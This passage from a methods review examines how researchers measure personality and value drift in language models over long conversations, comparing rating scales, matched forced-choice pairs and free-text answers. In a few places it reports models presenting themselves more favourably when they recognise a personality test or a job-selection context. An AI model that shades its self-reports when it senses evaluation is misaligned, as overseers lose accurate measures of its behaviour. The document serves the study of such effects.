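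The researchers also tested question order by shuffling the items, grouping them by trait, or rotating through the five traits. The two GPT models kept similar profiles, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. These were also the two models that copied the planted answers completely, which suggests that dependence on visible answers causes at least part of the order effect. None of these models is current, so anyone running a new study would have to repeat the test on the model they use.

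### The Big Five before and after thirty rounds of discussion

The newest of these experiments comes closest to the design a drift study needs. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of Qwen3-122B a budget to divide. Each copy received a private briefing that favoured certain kinds of spending. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds and could access earlier rounds through a memory module. Before and after the discussion, each copy filled in the BFI-10 by returning ten whole numbers in one reply.

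The researchers added up how far each copy's five trait scores had moved, ignoring the direction. They also ran groups with no discussion, and groups in which each copy wrote its thoughts alone for about as many turns as the discussions lasted. The table shows the average total change for two budgets, one for a community grant and one for a company's transition to AI.

| Between the two questionnaires | Community grant | Company transition |
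|---|---|---|
| No briefing, no discussion | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and solitary writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |

With the briefing held constant, discussion added about 0.9 points, or 0.18 per trait. The first two rows show how much the scores moved without any conversation. Zheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, so answers varied by chance. Among the copies with neither briefing nor discussion, only 4% (community grant) and 21% (company transition) had the same scores both times. Without these controls, the discussion would have appeared to cause the entire change of more than 0.3 points per trait.

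When the researchers repeated the questionnaires at temperature zero, the copies that had only a briefing gave identical answers both times, while the discussion still produced total changes of 1.23 and 1.09 points. So the effect isn't just random variation. But it may have little to do with talking to others, since solitary writing produced about three quarters of the added change and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Averaged over the two scenarios, five other models also changed more after discussion, though by very different amounts, and DeepSeek-V3 showed almost no effect in one scenario.

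The direction of the change depended on the topic. After the discussion of the community grant, extraversion rose by 0.30 points and neuroticism by 0.36, compared with the copies that received only a briefing. After the discussion of the company's transition, agreeableness fell by 0.26 and openness by 0.36. A uniform bias can't cause these shifts, because it cancels out on the BFI-10. But the questionnaire has only two items per trait, so a different reaction to a single statement is enough to move a score. The copy that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail lost a full point of extraversion, which could result from one-point changes in two ratings.

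Zheng and colleagues report trait scores but not the bias. They have released the raw answers from both questionnaires, so anyone could calculate whether the forward and reverse ratings rose or fell together. This would give a first direct estimate of how much answering style changes over a long interaction.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) illustrates that such a question is much harder to answer without reverse-keyed items. Five models played patients and completed the EDE-Q over nine exchanges of neutral conversation. Higher ratings on this questionnaire always mean more severe symptoms. Self-ratings rose in four of the five models. They rose most on items about restricting food, by 0.21 to 0.74 points, and by no more than 0.11 on items about concern with body shape.

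A uniform bias should raise both sets of ratings equally, unless the shape ratings are already too close to the top of the scale to rise much. The study describes such a ceiling pattern, so the uneven increase doesn't rule out bias. For Gemini and DeepSeek, observers' ratings of the dialogue rose along with the self-ratings, so something in the text seems to have changed in the same direction as the score. For GPT 5.4, observers' ratings fell, so they don't support its higher self-ratings.

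### Whether a conversation changes how a model uses the scale

A cheerful or emotional conversation might make a model choose higher numbers for everything. No study described here has tested this conjecture with opposite statements, but one experiment gives some reason to take it seriously. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they currently were, from 0 to 9, after each turn of 100 ten-turn conversations. The researchers also measured each state in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

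Average ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity all rose between the first and tenth turns, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The internal measure of impulsivity also rose over these turns, but those of happiness, interest and focus fell. At any turn, a model that rated one state highly also tended to rate the others highly, with an average correlation of 0.23. The internal measures taken before the question had a slightly negative average correlation of −0.10.

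We would expect this if the conversation shifted how the model uses numbers and the question had only a limited influence. The ratings also correlated with ratings of how the user seemed, almost as strongly as with third-person ratings of the assistant. Martorell and Bianchi do not frame their results as response bias, and other explanations are possible, such as a general good mood in the conversation that affects all the ratings but that the four internal measures miss. The four ratings correlated less with one another in larger models, so any shared bias may be weaker in the much larger commercial models.

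The timing of the questions also affects the result, because the change appeared to be strongest between the first and second turns. Martorell and Bianchi removed each question from the conversation after asking it, so their data don't show whether asking alters later turns.

Their experiment bears on another conjecture, that asking for a single digit disturbs the character the researcher wants to measure. Gaston normally boasts in full sentences. A model told to return only a number from 1 to 5 can't speak that way, and it may answer as its default persona instead. Digit ratings would then make the character look weaker than it is in ordinary replies, and they could fail to show its later decline.

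Martorell and Bianchi found that a rating question moved the internal measures by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position in the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous answer moved them just as far. The questions shared a template that asked for only a number, so asking for a number may matter more than the subject of the question. Any abrupt question may also have this effect.

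Researchers could test directly whether the answer format distorts measured drift by using two copies of the same conversation. On one copy, they would ask for a digit alone, and on the other, for a sentence in the character's voice that ends with the digit. The format distorts the measured drift if the difference between the two ratings grows from early to late in the conversation, but not if it stays the same.

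### Measuring drift without asking for a rating

Other researchers don't use rating scales. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, wrote 100 system prompts whose effects a short program can check. One prompt was an instruction to reply only in French. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the user's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. For this prompt, the program estimated how much of the reply was in French, which gave a stability score between 0 and 1.

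Llama-2-chat-70B's average score over 200 conversations fell during the eight rounds. The model also began to follow the system prompt of the chatbot it was talking to, although it could see only that chatbot's messages. Li and colleagues suspected that the model paid less attention to its own system prompt as the text grew longer. Neither acquiescence nor copied ratings can affect this score. But it measures whether the model still follows an instruction, so it can't be used on a model without an assigned character. A change in the score also doesn't necessarily mean a change in personality, since a model that stops speaking French hasn't necessarily become less agreeable.

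Researchers can use judge models to infer traits from the dialogue itself. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) assigned two models high or low levels of the Big Five traits, had them talk to each other, and used several judges to infer the assigned levels from the text. How well the models kept their traits depended strongly on which models took part and the type of discussion.

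Activations can be measured without a rating or a judge. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, from 2026, measured the activations of Gemma-2-27B along directions that correspond to personality traits. In 2,940 simulated conversations, the model took on its user's style without being told to, becoming more ironic with ironic users and more diplomatic with diplomatic ones. The differences between contrasting users were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations. A judge model and simple text features supported the finding that the visible replies changed too.

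Even with neutral users, topic category explained 53% to 64% of the variation in the model's position on these trait directions. Creative writing and politics lay at opposite ends of a dimension from agreeable to antagonistic. *The Assistant Axis* also reports that in some writing conversations, the model starts far from its usual assistant character and later moves back towards it. A model that discusses a poem at message 10 and an election at message 200 may therefore differ between the two probes because the topic changed, and could return to its earlier state when the topic changes back. To separate the effects of topic and conversation length, the researcher can return to the first topic before the last probe, or compare the long conversation with a short one on the same final topic.

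## Forced choice between statements as an alternative to rating scales

A model may describe itself more favourably at one probe than at another, even when the topic stays the same. Rating scales don't prevent this, because the model rates each item separately and can give a 5 to "Love to help others", a 5 to "Carry out my plans" and a 1 to "Get stressed out easily". Reverse-keyed items don't help, since Meyer and colleagues count this kind of flattery as part of the trait. In a forced choice, the model must pick between statements, and if both look equally good, it can't simply pick the flattering one.

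### How much models flatter themselves

In the 1950s, the psychologist Allen Edwards described social desirability as the relationship between how desirable a trait seems and how likely people are to claim it. Psychologists test for it with statements that sound clearly good or bad. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the example "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

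Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this bias in Big Five ratings. They gave models 100 items in batches of 1 to 20 and started a new chat for each batch. GPT-4's ratings became more socially desirable as the number of items per batch increased.

| GPT-4's score (1–5) | One item per chat | Twenty items per chat |
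|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of people's scores. Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could name the source of five random items with over 90% accuracy. When GPT-4 was told that it was taking a Big Five survey, one item had about the same effect as five items had when it wasn't told.

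Agreement bias can explain only part of the change. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.76 points on average when all items were forward-keyed and by 0.37 when all were reverse-keyed. A growing tendency to agree would push the scores in opposite directions in these two versions, so averaging them roughly cancels its effect and leaves about 0.57 points for social desirability. This estimate is rough because scores on the original mix of items moved by 0.81 points, more than in either version, while the equation for response bias predicts a change between the two.

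Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also respond to hints. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about 1,000 everyday situations for each Dark Triad trait. Each situation came with four possible reactions, two of which expressed the trait. In the baseline prompt, they promised that the answers were private. In another version, they described the test as part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre, but did not ask the model to make a good impression.

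When the prompt mentioned the job, most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic reactions, and all seven chose fewer psychopathic ones, although some had chosen very few without it. Replacing the job with a court assessment had a weaker and less consistent effect. If a conversation turns to job applications between two probes, a model could therefore describe itself more favorably even if nothing else has changed.

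Forced choice alone doesn't prevent flattering answers. The models in this experiment chose between options instead of rating them, but two of the four reactions in each situation looked better than the other two.

### Pairs of equally desirable statements

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) pairs statements that measure different traits but look about equally good or bad. The table shows four of the 30 pairs, with each statement's desirability on a scale from 1 to 9.

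| Statement | Desirability | Statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am concerned about others (agreeableness) | 8.87 | Carry out my plans (conscientiousness) | 8.87 |
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Worry about things (neuroticism) | 2.70 | Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas (low openness) | 2.63 |
| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

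Choosing "Respect others" over "Remain calm under pressure" doesn't make a model look better, because the two statements are about equally attractive. In the last pair, the model has to choose which of two unattractive statements fits it better.

Okada and colleagues got the desirability scores by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement 30 times. As a check, both models rated 100 adjectives that already had human ratings, and the model ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. An optimisation program then searched 98 statements for the set of 30 pairs with the smallest possible mismatch in desirability. The largest gap within a pair is 0.18 points. Each trait appears in 12 pairs, three with each of the other four traits.

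The ratings describe what is desirable in an adult in general, but what looks good depends on the situation. When Popa and colleagues described a test for a senior manager who would have to make decisions that hurt employees, most models chose more Machiavellian and narcissistic reactions. "Complete tasks successfully" and "Treat all people equally" are a matched pair, both rated 9.00, but the first may look better in a coding session and the second in a conversation about discrimination. If the topic changes between two probes, the model may switch its choice even though neither trait has changed. A researcher could check for this by having the model rate the desirability of the statements in separate copies of both conversations.

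### Why counting choices gives only relative scores

Forced-choice tests can also have more than two statements in a block. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three common types, in which the respondent picks the statement that fits them best, ranks all the statements, or marks the ones that fit best and worst. The simplest way to score any of them is to count points for each trait.

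Suppose a test has three pairs of statements, one for each two-trait combination of agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. All the statements are flattering. From each pair, the model picks the statement whose trait it has more of, and that trait gets one point.

| | True levels (A, C, E) | Points (A, C, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Message 10 | 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Message 200, if all three traits fall by 1 | 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 | 2, 1, 0 |
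| Message 200, if only agreeableness falls by 1 | 3.5, 4.0, 3.0 | 1, 2, 0 |

The points always add up to three. If the model becomes less agreeable, less conscientious and less extraverted by the same amount, its choices stay the same and the test shows no drift. If only agreeableness falls, conscientiousness appears to rise. The scores are therefore ipsative, like centred value scores.

A fixed total also makes unrelated traits look related. If five scores vary equally and always add up to the same number, the average correlation between them must be −0.25. A researcher might then report that models become less conscientious as they become more agreeable, when the scoring alone produced the correlation.

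Losing the overall level is less of a problem for values, since researchers who centre PVQ scores already remove it. For the Big Five, a general fall in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness would be an important finding, and counting choices could miss it.

### Scores from hidden utilities

Item response theory offers a way to recover more than relative scores. It is a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's traits and the properties of the items together. The version for comparisons bears the name of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each statement has a hidden utility for the respondent, meaning how well it fits, and that the choice depends on the difference between two utilities:

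utility = discrimination × trait

signal = (utility of the right statement − utility of the left statement) / √2

Discrimination measures how strongly a statement depends on its trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The trait value is the respondent's position relative to an average of 0. Respondents are more likely to favour the statement on the right when the signal is higher. Dividing by √2 only keeps the scale comparable with that of single ratings.

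Okada and colleagues used a graded version, in which the respondent answers from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). Each pair has six thresholds separating the seven answers, and the further the signal is above a threshold, the more likely the answer is to fall above it too. The thresholds also account for statements that appeal to everyone regardless of their traits.

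The example below puts "Am concerned about others" on the left and "Carry out my plans" on the right, and omits the division by √2. In the third column, both statements have a discrimination of 1. In the last column, the left statement has a discrimination of 1.5 and the right one 0.5.

| | Agreeableness, conscientiousness | Difference with equal discriminations | Difference with unequal discriminations |
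|---|---|---|---|
| Message 10 | 1, 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Both traits rise by 1 | 2, 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Only agreeableness falls by 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal discriminations, the difference stays at −1 when both traits rise, so the pair, like a simple count, cannot detect a shared rise. With unequal discriminations, the difference changes from −1.5 to −2.5 because the rise adds more to the left statement. Over many pairs, the fitted model can use such changes to estimate each trait's level as well as the order of the traits. These scores no longer have a fixed total, so researchers can compare them between respondents and between two points in time.

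Pairs with opposite keying reveal the most about the overall trait level, but they are also the easiest to fake. If the right statement were "Shirk my duties", a rise in both traits would increase the utility of the left statement, "Am concerned about others", and reduce that of the right one. But the left statement has a desirability of 8.87 and the right one 1.03, so any model giving socially desirable answers would choose the left.

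### Honest and flattering answers from nine models

To test the matched pairs, Okada and colleagues used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 synthetic personas. The researchers drew five trait scores for each persona, with the traits correlated much as they are in people, and turned the scores into descriptions using adjectives and qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit".

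Every persona answered the same 60 statements in two formats, as separate ratings from 1 to 7 and as 30 pairs. Each persona completed both formats twice, once with an instruction to be as honest as possible and once with an instruction to give "a really good impression". The researchers fitted one item response model to all the ratings and another to all the pair judgements. For each model and trait, they subtracted each persona's honest score from its good-impression score, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences.

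| | Separate ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Significant shifts, out of 45 (9 models × 5 traits) | 45 | 4 |
| Match with the assigned persona | often higher | lower, but mostly a correlation of at least 0.50 |

With ratings, every model shifted towards the desirable end of all five traits. With matched pairs, most of these shifts became small, although a few models still shifted noticeably. The researchers checked whether answers matched the assigned persona because a format could also reduce the shifts by making all the answers uninformative. For example, a model that answered 4 ("About the same") to every pair would show no shift, but its answers would give no information about the persona.

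The match was somewhat worse with pairs, but Okada and colleagues point out that the rating format collected twice as many answers, which by itself makes scores more precise. So it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the number of answers.

Having fewer answers may also exaggerate the benefit. It makes scores noisier, which increases their standard deviation and makes the standardised shift smaller even if the average change is the same. An average change of 0.3 gives a shift of 1.0 if the standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.5 if it is 0.6. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less with pairs.

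A more basic limit is that, if low neuroticism counts as desirable, both statements in each of the 30 matched pairs describe the desirable end of their trait, or both describe the undesirable end. When all five traits become more desirable together, the two utilities in a pair therefore rise or fall together, and the signal changes only as far as the statements' discriminations differ. The instruction to make a good impression produced this kind of change in the ratings. The shifts with pairs may therefore have been small because the format gave the models little opportunity to present themselves more favorably. A real improvement in all five traits would be similarly hard to detect.

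The same limit may have contributed to the poorer match with the personas. The assigned traits were correlated, so some personas had desirable scores on most traits and others had undesirable ones. Matched pairs are worst at measuring this overall difference.

### Ranking three statements at a time

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats without asking models to fake. The researchers divided the 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO into blocks of three statements from different traits and asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rank the statements in each block. Statements in the same block differed in desirability by up to two points on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than in the 30 pairs. The researchers presented each block in all six orders and used five groupings of the items.

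They scored the rankings by adding up points. A forward-keyed statement got 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, and a reverse-keyed statement got the opposite. If all three statements in a block are keyed the same way, their points always add up to zero.

In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. Ranking separated the two high traits more clearly, usually in favour of conscientiousness, and lowered extraversion further. Li and colleagues consider the lower extraversion scores closer to the models' real characteristics, since a model has no social needs. But ranking can only raise some traits' scores by lowering others, and the study had no independent measure of extraversion to show which format was right.

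The main argument for ranking was its higher consistency. On an index with a maximum of 1, GPT-4o scored 0.92 with rankings and 0.73 with ratings, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.82 and 0.33. Only GLM-4-9B did better with ratings. However, the index measures something different in each format. For ratings, it measures how closely the forward-keyed items agree with the reverse-keyed items after the latter's scores are flipped. For rankings, it measures how often the model puts two statements in the same order when the layout of the block changes.

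The ranking index also can't fall below 0.5, the score of a model that always ranks the statements in the order they appear. A model that ranks at random would score about 0.66 on average, so GLM-4-9B's 0.78 is not much above chance, while GPT-4o's 0.92 shows a fairly stable order. The rating index can fall almost to zero, so comparing a model's scores on the two indices doesn't show which format is more reliable.

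GPT-4o's low rating score of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of 1.9 points on the seven-point scale between forward-keyed items and reverse-keyed items after flipping. The prompt asked how similar each statement was to the model's nature "as an AI language model", so a model might reject both a statement about enjoying parties and one about avoiding crowds because neither applies to it. It can't reject every statement in a ranking, so this inconsistency disappears from the scores even though the statements still don't apply.

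### Whether forcing a choice distorts the answer

A model may have no preference between two options, or may prefer a mixture of both. Forcing it to choose one can suggest a preference that it wouldn't express in its own words. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for its benchmark, in which models choose between two acceptable courses of action that stand for opposite cultural values, such as obedience and autonomy.

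The studies that Didenko and colleagues review differ on the direction in which forced choice distorts answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers were evenly spread after correcting for option order, which suggests that forced choice can hide preferences or that the models had none. Kabir and colleagues found that models' cultural leanings became stronger when they could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found similar answers in both formats. In a spot check for the benchmark CDEval, five of six free answers from GPT-4 took neither side, so a forced choice would have turned a balanced view into a one-sided one. Didenko and colleagues also quote a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

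The distortion can also be small. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways to handle its emotions. When it instead rated all three options from 1 to 5, the links between the characters' traits and their strategies remained largely the same. In both formats, for example, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express their feelings genuinely.

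A graded scale with a neutral option, like the one for the matched pairs, avoids part of the problem because a model with no preference can answer "About the same". But it also lets the model avoid difficult choices, so a researcher should count the neutral answers at each probe, as with ratings.

*GYROval* shows how one response effect can replace another. Of the 141 items whose direction Didenko and colleagues could identify automatically, 129 had the counted value (for example, autonomy) in the second option. The main test of 20 models used a fixed order. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but the records don't show how many items or models it covered. The second options were also slightly longer and more cautiously worded.

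A growing preference for the second option would look like a change in values on such a test. Suppose a model chooses the counted value in 60% of the items at message 10, but by message 200 it picks the second option in a random fifth of the items regardless of content. If the counted value is the second option in 91.5% of the items, the model's score rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 91.5% = 66%. If the counted value were the second option in half of the items, the score would fall slightly, to 58%.

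Repeating each item doesn't reveal a preference for an option's position, because a model that always picks the second option would also answer consistently. Most models in *GYROval* gave the same answer in nearly all of 30 or more repetitions at temperature zero.

The kind of situation in the question also has to stay the same between probes. On average, models chose the counted value in 80% of items that asked them to judge somebody else's behaviour, but in only 57% of items where they acted for a user. Switching from one kind to the other would produce an apparent drift of more than 20 percentage points even if the model had not changed.

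### Using matched pairs to track drift

Matched pairs have two advantages for a drift study. A model that begins to agree with everything has no "agree" option to choose, and a model that begins to flatter itself can't favour all its good traits at once. If the ratings for all five traits improve during a conversation but the choices stay the same, the researcher has reason to doubt that five separate traits have changed.

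With forced choice, the researcher has to deal with a model's preference for the left or right statement. The lottery tasks used by Meyer and colleagues showed that changing from ratings to choices doesn't remove directional bias. Okada and colleagues randomly assigned the two statements to the left and right. In a drift study, it is safer to present each pair in both arrangements and to do so the same way at every probe.

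As with reversed rating scales, averaging the two answers cancels a symmetric position effect. Suppose a model answers 3 when "Respect others" is on the left and 6 when it is on the right. Subtracting the second answer from 8 converts it to 2, and the average of 3 and 2 is 2.5, a moderate preference for "Respect others". The unconverted answers average 4.5, so the model leans half a point to the right of the neutral 4.

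Asking all 30 pairs in both arrangements takes 60 questions, as many as rating the 60 statements once. A very short version is hardly possible, because each choice involves two traits and a change in one choice doesn't show which trait changed. If a model stops preferring "Respect others" to "Remain calm under pressure", it may have become less agreeable or less neurotic. To tell which, the researcher needs to check whether the model also chooses statements about the other three traits over those about agreeableness.

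Fitting the model is the larger obstacle. Okada and colleagues estimated the discriminations and thresholds from up to 900 questionnaires per format (nine models, 50 personas and two instructions). A researcher who probes one model twice has only two questionnaires, far too few to estimate these values. One solution is to run the same probes in many conversations and with many personas. Another is to take the discriminations and thresholds from the published data, assuming they also hold for a new model in the middle of a long conversation. Nobody has tested that assumption, because researchers have so far given the pairs only at the start of a chat.

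Without a fitted model, the researcher can still report how the choices between specific traits changed, as long as the conclusions only describe traits relative to each other. The matched pairs are most useful alongside balanced ratings of the same statements, collected on separate copies of the conversation.

| Change in the balanced ratings | Change in the matched pairs | Likely explanations |
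|---|---|---|
| All five traits become more desirable | None | More flattering self-description, or a real change in all five |
| Agreeableness falls, the others stay the same | Agreeableness loses to all the others | A fall in self-described agreeableness |
| Agreeableness falls, the others stay the same | None | Chance, or too few pairs to detect the change |
| None | Agreeableness loses to all the others | Chance, or a new topic that makes the other statements look better |

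Adding more pairs does not resolve the ambiguity in the first row, because a model that has become better in every respect can give the same ratings and make the same choices as one that only describes itself as better. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

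## Ratings compared with answers in the model's own words

Researchers can also gather evidence outside the questionnaire by having a model answer in its own words, with no first option to favour and no earlier ratings to copy. They collect two kinds of answers. In one, the model describes itself, for example in reply to "How do you treat people who need help?" In the other, it answers a question about something else, such as "My brother has lost his job and wants to move in with me. What should I do?", and the researcher infers a value, such as benevolence or security, from the advice.

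A model can describe itself as caring and still advise caution, so its self-descriptions can change during a conversation while its advice stays the same, or the reverse.

### Political propositions with and without options

In an early comparison, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 political propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Its four answer options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant of ten models gave a valid answer to only about three quarters of the propositions, and four models gave no valid answers. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed in 95 that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it presented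 arguments for both sides.

In the main comparison, the researchers therefore pressured GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B by adding "or I will lose my job" to the multiple-choice instruction to pick an option. In the open format, the same models wrote texts such as blog posts about each proposition and had to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified these texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels for 199 of 200 texts.

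The researchers used ten wordings of each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. In all 42 cases, the model agreed in the multiple-choice format and disagreed in the open one.

This one-sided pattern looks more like response bias than like two sets of political views. The answer options may have encouraged agreement, or the writing tasks may have encouraged disagreement, so it isn't clear which format was biased. Röttger and colleagues also report that the open answers were generally more right-leaning on economics and more libertarian on social questions. But if every changed answer went from agreement to disagreement, the wording of the propositions determines the political direction of the change. A model that stops agreeing with left-wing economic statements moves to the right, whatever the reason. Presenting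 reversed versions of the propositions in both formats would help to separate response bias from a difference in political views.

The open answers also depended on small changes in the prompt. When the task changed, for example from a blog post to a podcast, Mistral took opposite sides on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. When the multiple-choice question was reworded, Mistral did so on 14 and GPT-3.5 on 23. Free text was therefore somewhat more stable, though a general tendency to disagree could account for that. A drift study has to keep both the writing task and the order of the options the same at every probe.

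Both models are now old, but a later study, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), also found that answers depended on the output format. It analysed 156,000 responses to the same test from six models. It also searched the open texts for recurring arguments and found that the texts had more in common than their stances alone suggested. A model could therefore switch from "agree" to "disagree" during a conversation while its arguments hardly changed. But Moore and colleagues, discussed under forced choice, found similar answers in both formats.

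*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still used fixed options because it needed millions of responses, and free answers would have taken far more computation. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) instead measured political bias from open answers to World Values Survey questions, using varied prompts and software that detects the stance of each answer.

### The same situations rated, chosen and answered freely

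Comparing answer formats directly requires using the same situations in each. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Twenty were chat models and 15 were base models, which have had no chat training. All had openly available weights, and the largest had about 35 billion parameters. The situations came from four collections and covered personal problems, everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts over the use of AI.

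Each situation came with two or five written responses. In the rating format, the model received one response at a time and rated how similar that response was to its own thoughts, on a six-point scale like the PVQ's. In the choice format, it chose between two responses, once in each order. In the free format, it received no responses and briefly wrote what should be done and why.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. For 10 of them, the ratings predicted the choices and the result passed every check set in advance. These 10 typically chose the response they had rated higher in about 73% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 86%. The other seven also scored above chance in all four collections, but each failed at least one check, such as having enough valid answers. Equal ratings counted as half a success, which may have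 made the relation between ratings and choices look weaker than it was.

Response order affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test this. Ten favoured the response labelled A and eight favoured B, and the share of A choices ranged from 39% to 66%.

Chetvergov and colleagues then converted the answers in each format into a profile of the ten Schwartz values. Within each model, they calculated the rank correlation between each pair of profiles. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers.

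Part of this gap probably comes from how the profiles were built. A program labelled each written response once with the values it expressed, and both the rating and choice profiles used those labels. If the program wrongly labelled a response as expressing security, the error entered both profiles and made them more alike. The free answers were new texts with their own labelling errors. The figures therefore don't show how much, if at all, a model's values change when it writes freely.

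The models also filled in the PVQ-40. The profile from this questionnaire had a median correlation of only 0.04 with the profile from the free answers. The table shows each value's average rank, from 1 (highest) to 10 (lowest). Each column averages over a different number of models, between 14 and 34.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Rated responses | Chosen responses | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
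| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity is next to last in the questionnaire but among the top three in every format based on situations. Universalism ranks high in the questionnaire and low in those formats. The subject matter explains some of the difference, because an everyday dilemma gives little reason to mention the welfare of all people or of nature. The leading value in the free answers was benevolence in one of the four collections, conformity in another and security in the remaining two. A researcher who uses the PVQ at message 10 and free answers at message 200 would therefore find a large apparent change in almost any model.

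### One model, one divorce, three answers

Chetvergov and colleagues describe a case in which GLM-4.7-Flash received a situation about a divorce and five possible responses. When the model rated the responses separately, it gave the highest average rating, 4.5 out of 6, to one that began "Focus on personal growth and building a support network". When it chose between pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons (against each of the other four, in both orders). When it answered in its own words, it recommended getting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to "regain control".

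These answers could all be right. A person might also approve of advice about personal growth, prefer another response when comparing the two, and think first of a lawyer when asked what to do. Only the free answer shows what the model brings up without prompting.

Across all the situations, the model's top two values were stimulation and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and benevolence in the choices, and security and achievement in the free answers. The profile from the choices is the least certain, because only 53% of the model's choices were in a valid format. An average of the three profiles would not match the results from any of the formats.

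In a drift study, ratings and free answers may therefore change separately. If a long conversation about legal disputes makes the model suggest lawyers sooner, its free answers may shift towards security while its ratings stay the same. The ratings would then not show a real change in the advice users receive.

### Personality items answered in sentences

The free answers in STONIC are advice, so they don't show how a model describes itself. To get self-descriptions, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the 44 BFI items as open questions about language in *LMLPA*. The item about doing things efficiently became "To what extent do you utilise your training dataset to answer questions efficiently?" The model had to explain its answer in one sentence containing "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". A second model read the sentence and rated the trait from 1 to 5.

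When the researchers reversed the order of the five frequency words in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo chose a different word for eight of the 44 questions. In one of these cases, the meaning of the answer didn't change. Asked how far its text could seem disrespectful, the model first wrote that it "never" produced such text, and then that it "always" tried to be respectful. A program that looked only for the frequency word would have recorded a change from one end of the scale to the other.

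After the researchers corrected this case by hand, agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the same model rated itself on the ordinary BFI and the researchers reversed the meaning of the numbers, agreement was only 0.40. This suggests that answers in sentences are more robust, but the two tests weren't equally hard. The sentence test changed the order of some words, while the BFI test required the model to use 5 for what had been 1. The items also differed, and the five frequency words are themselves a kind of rating scale.

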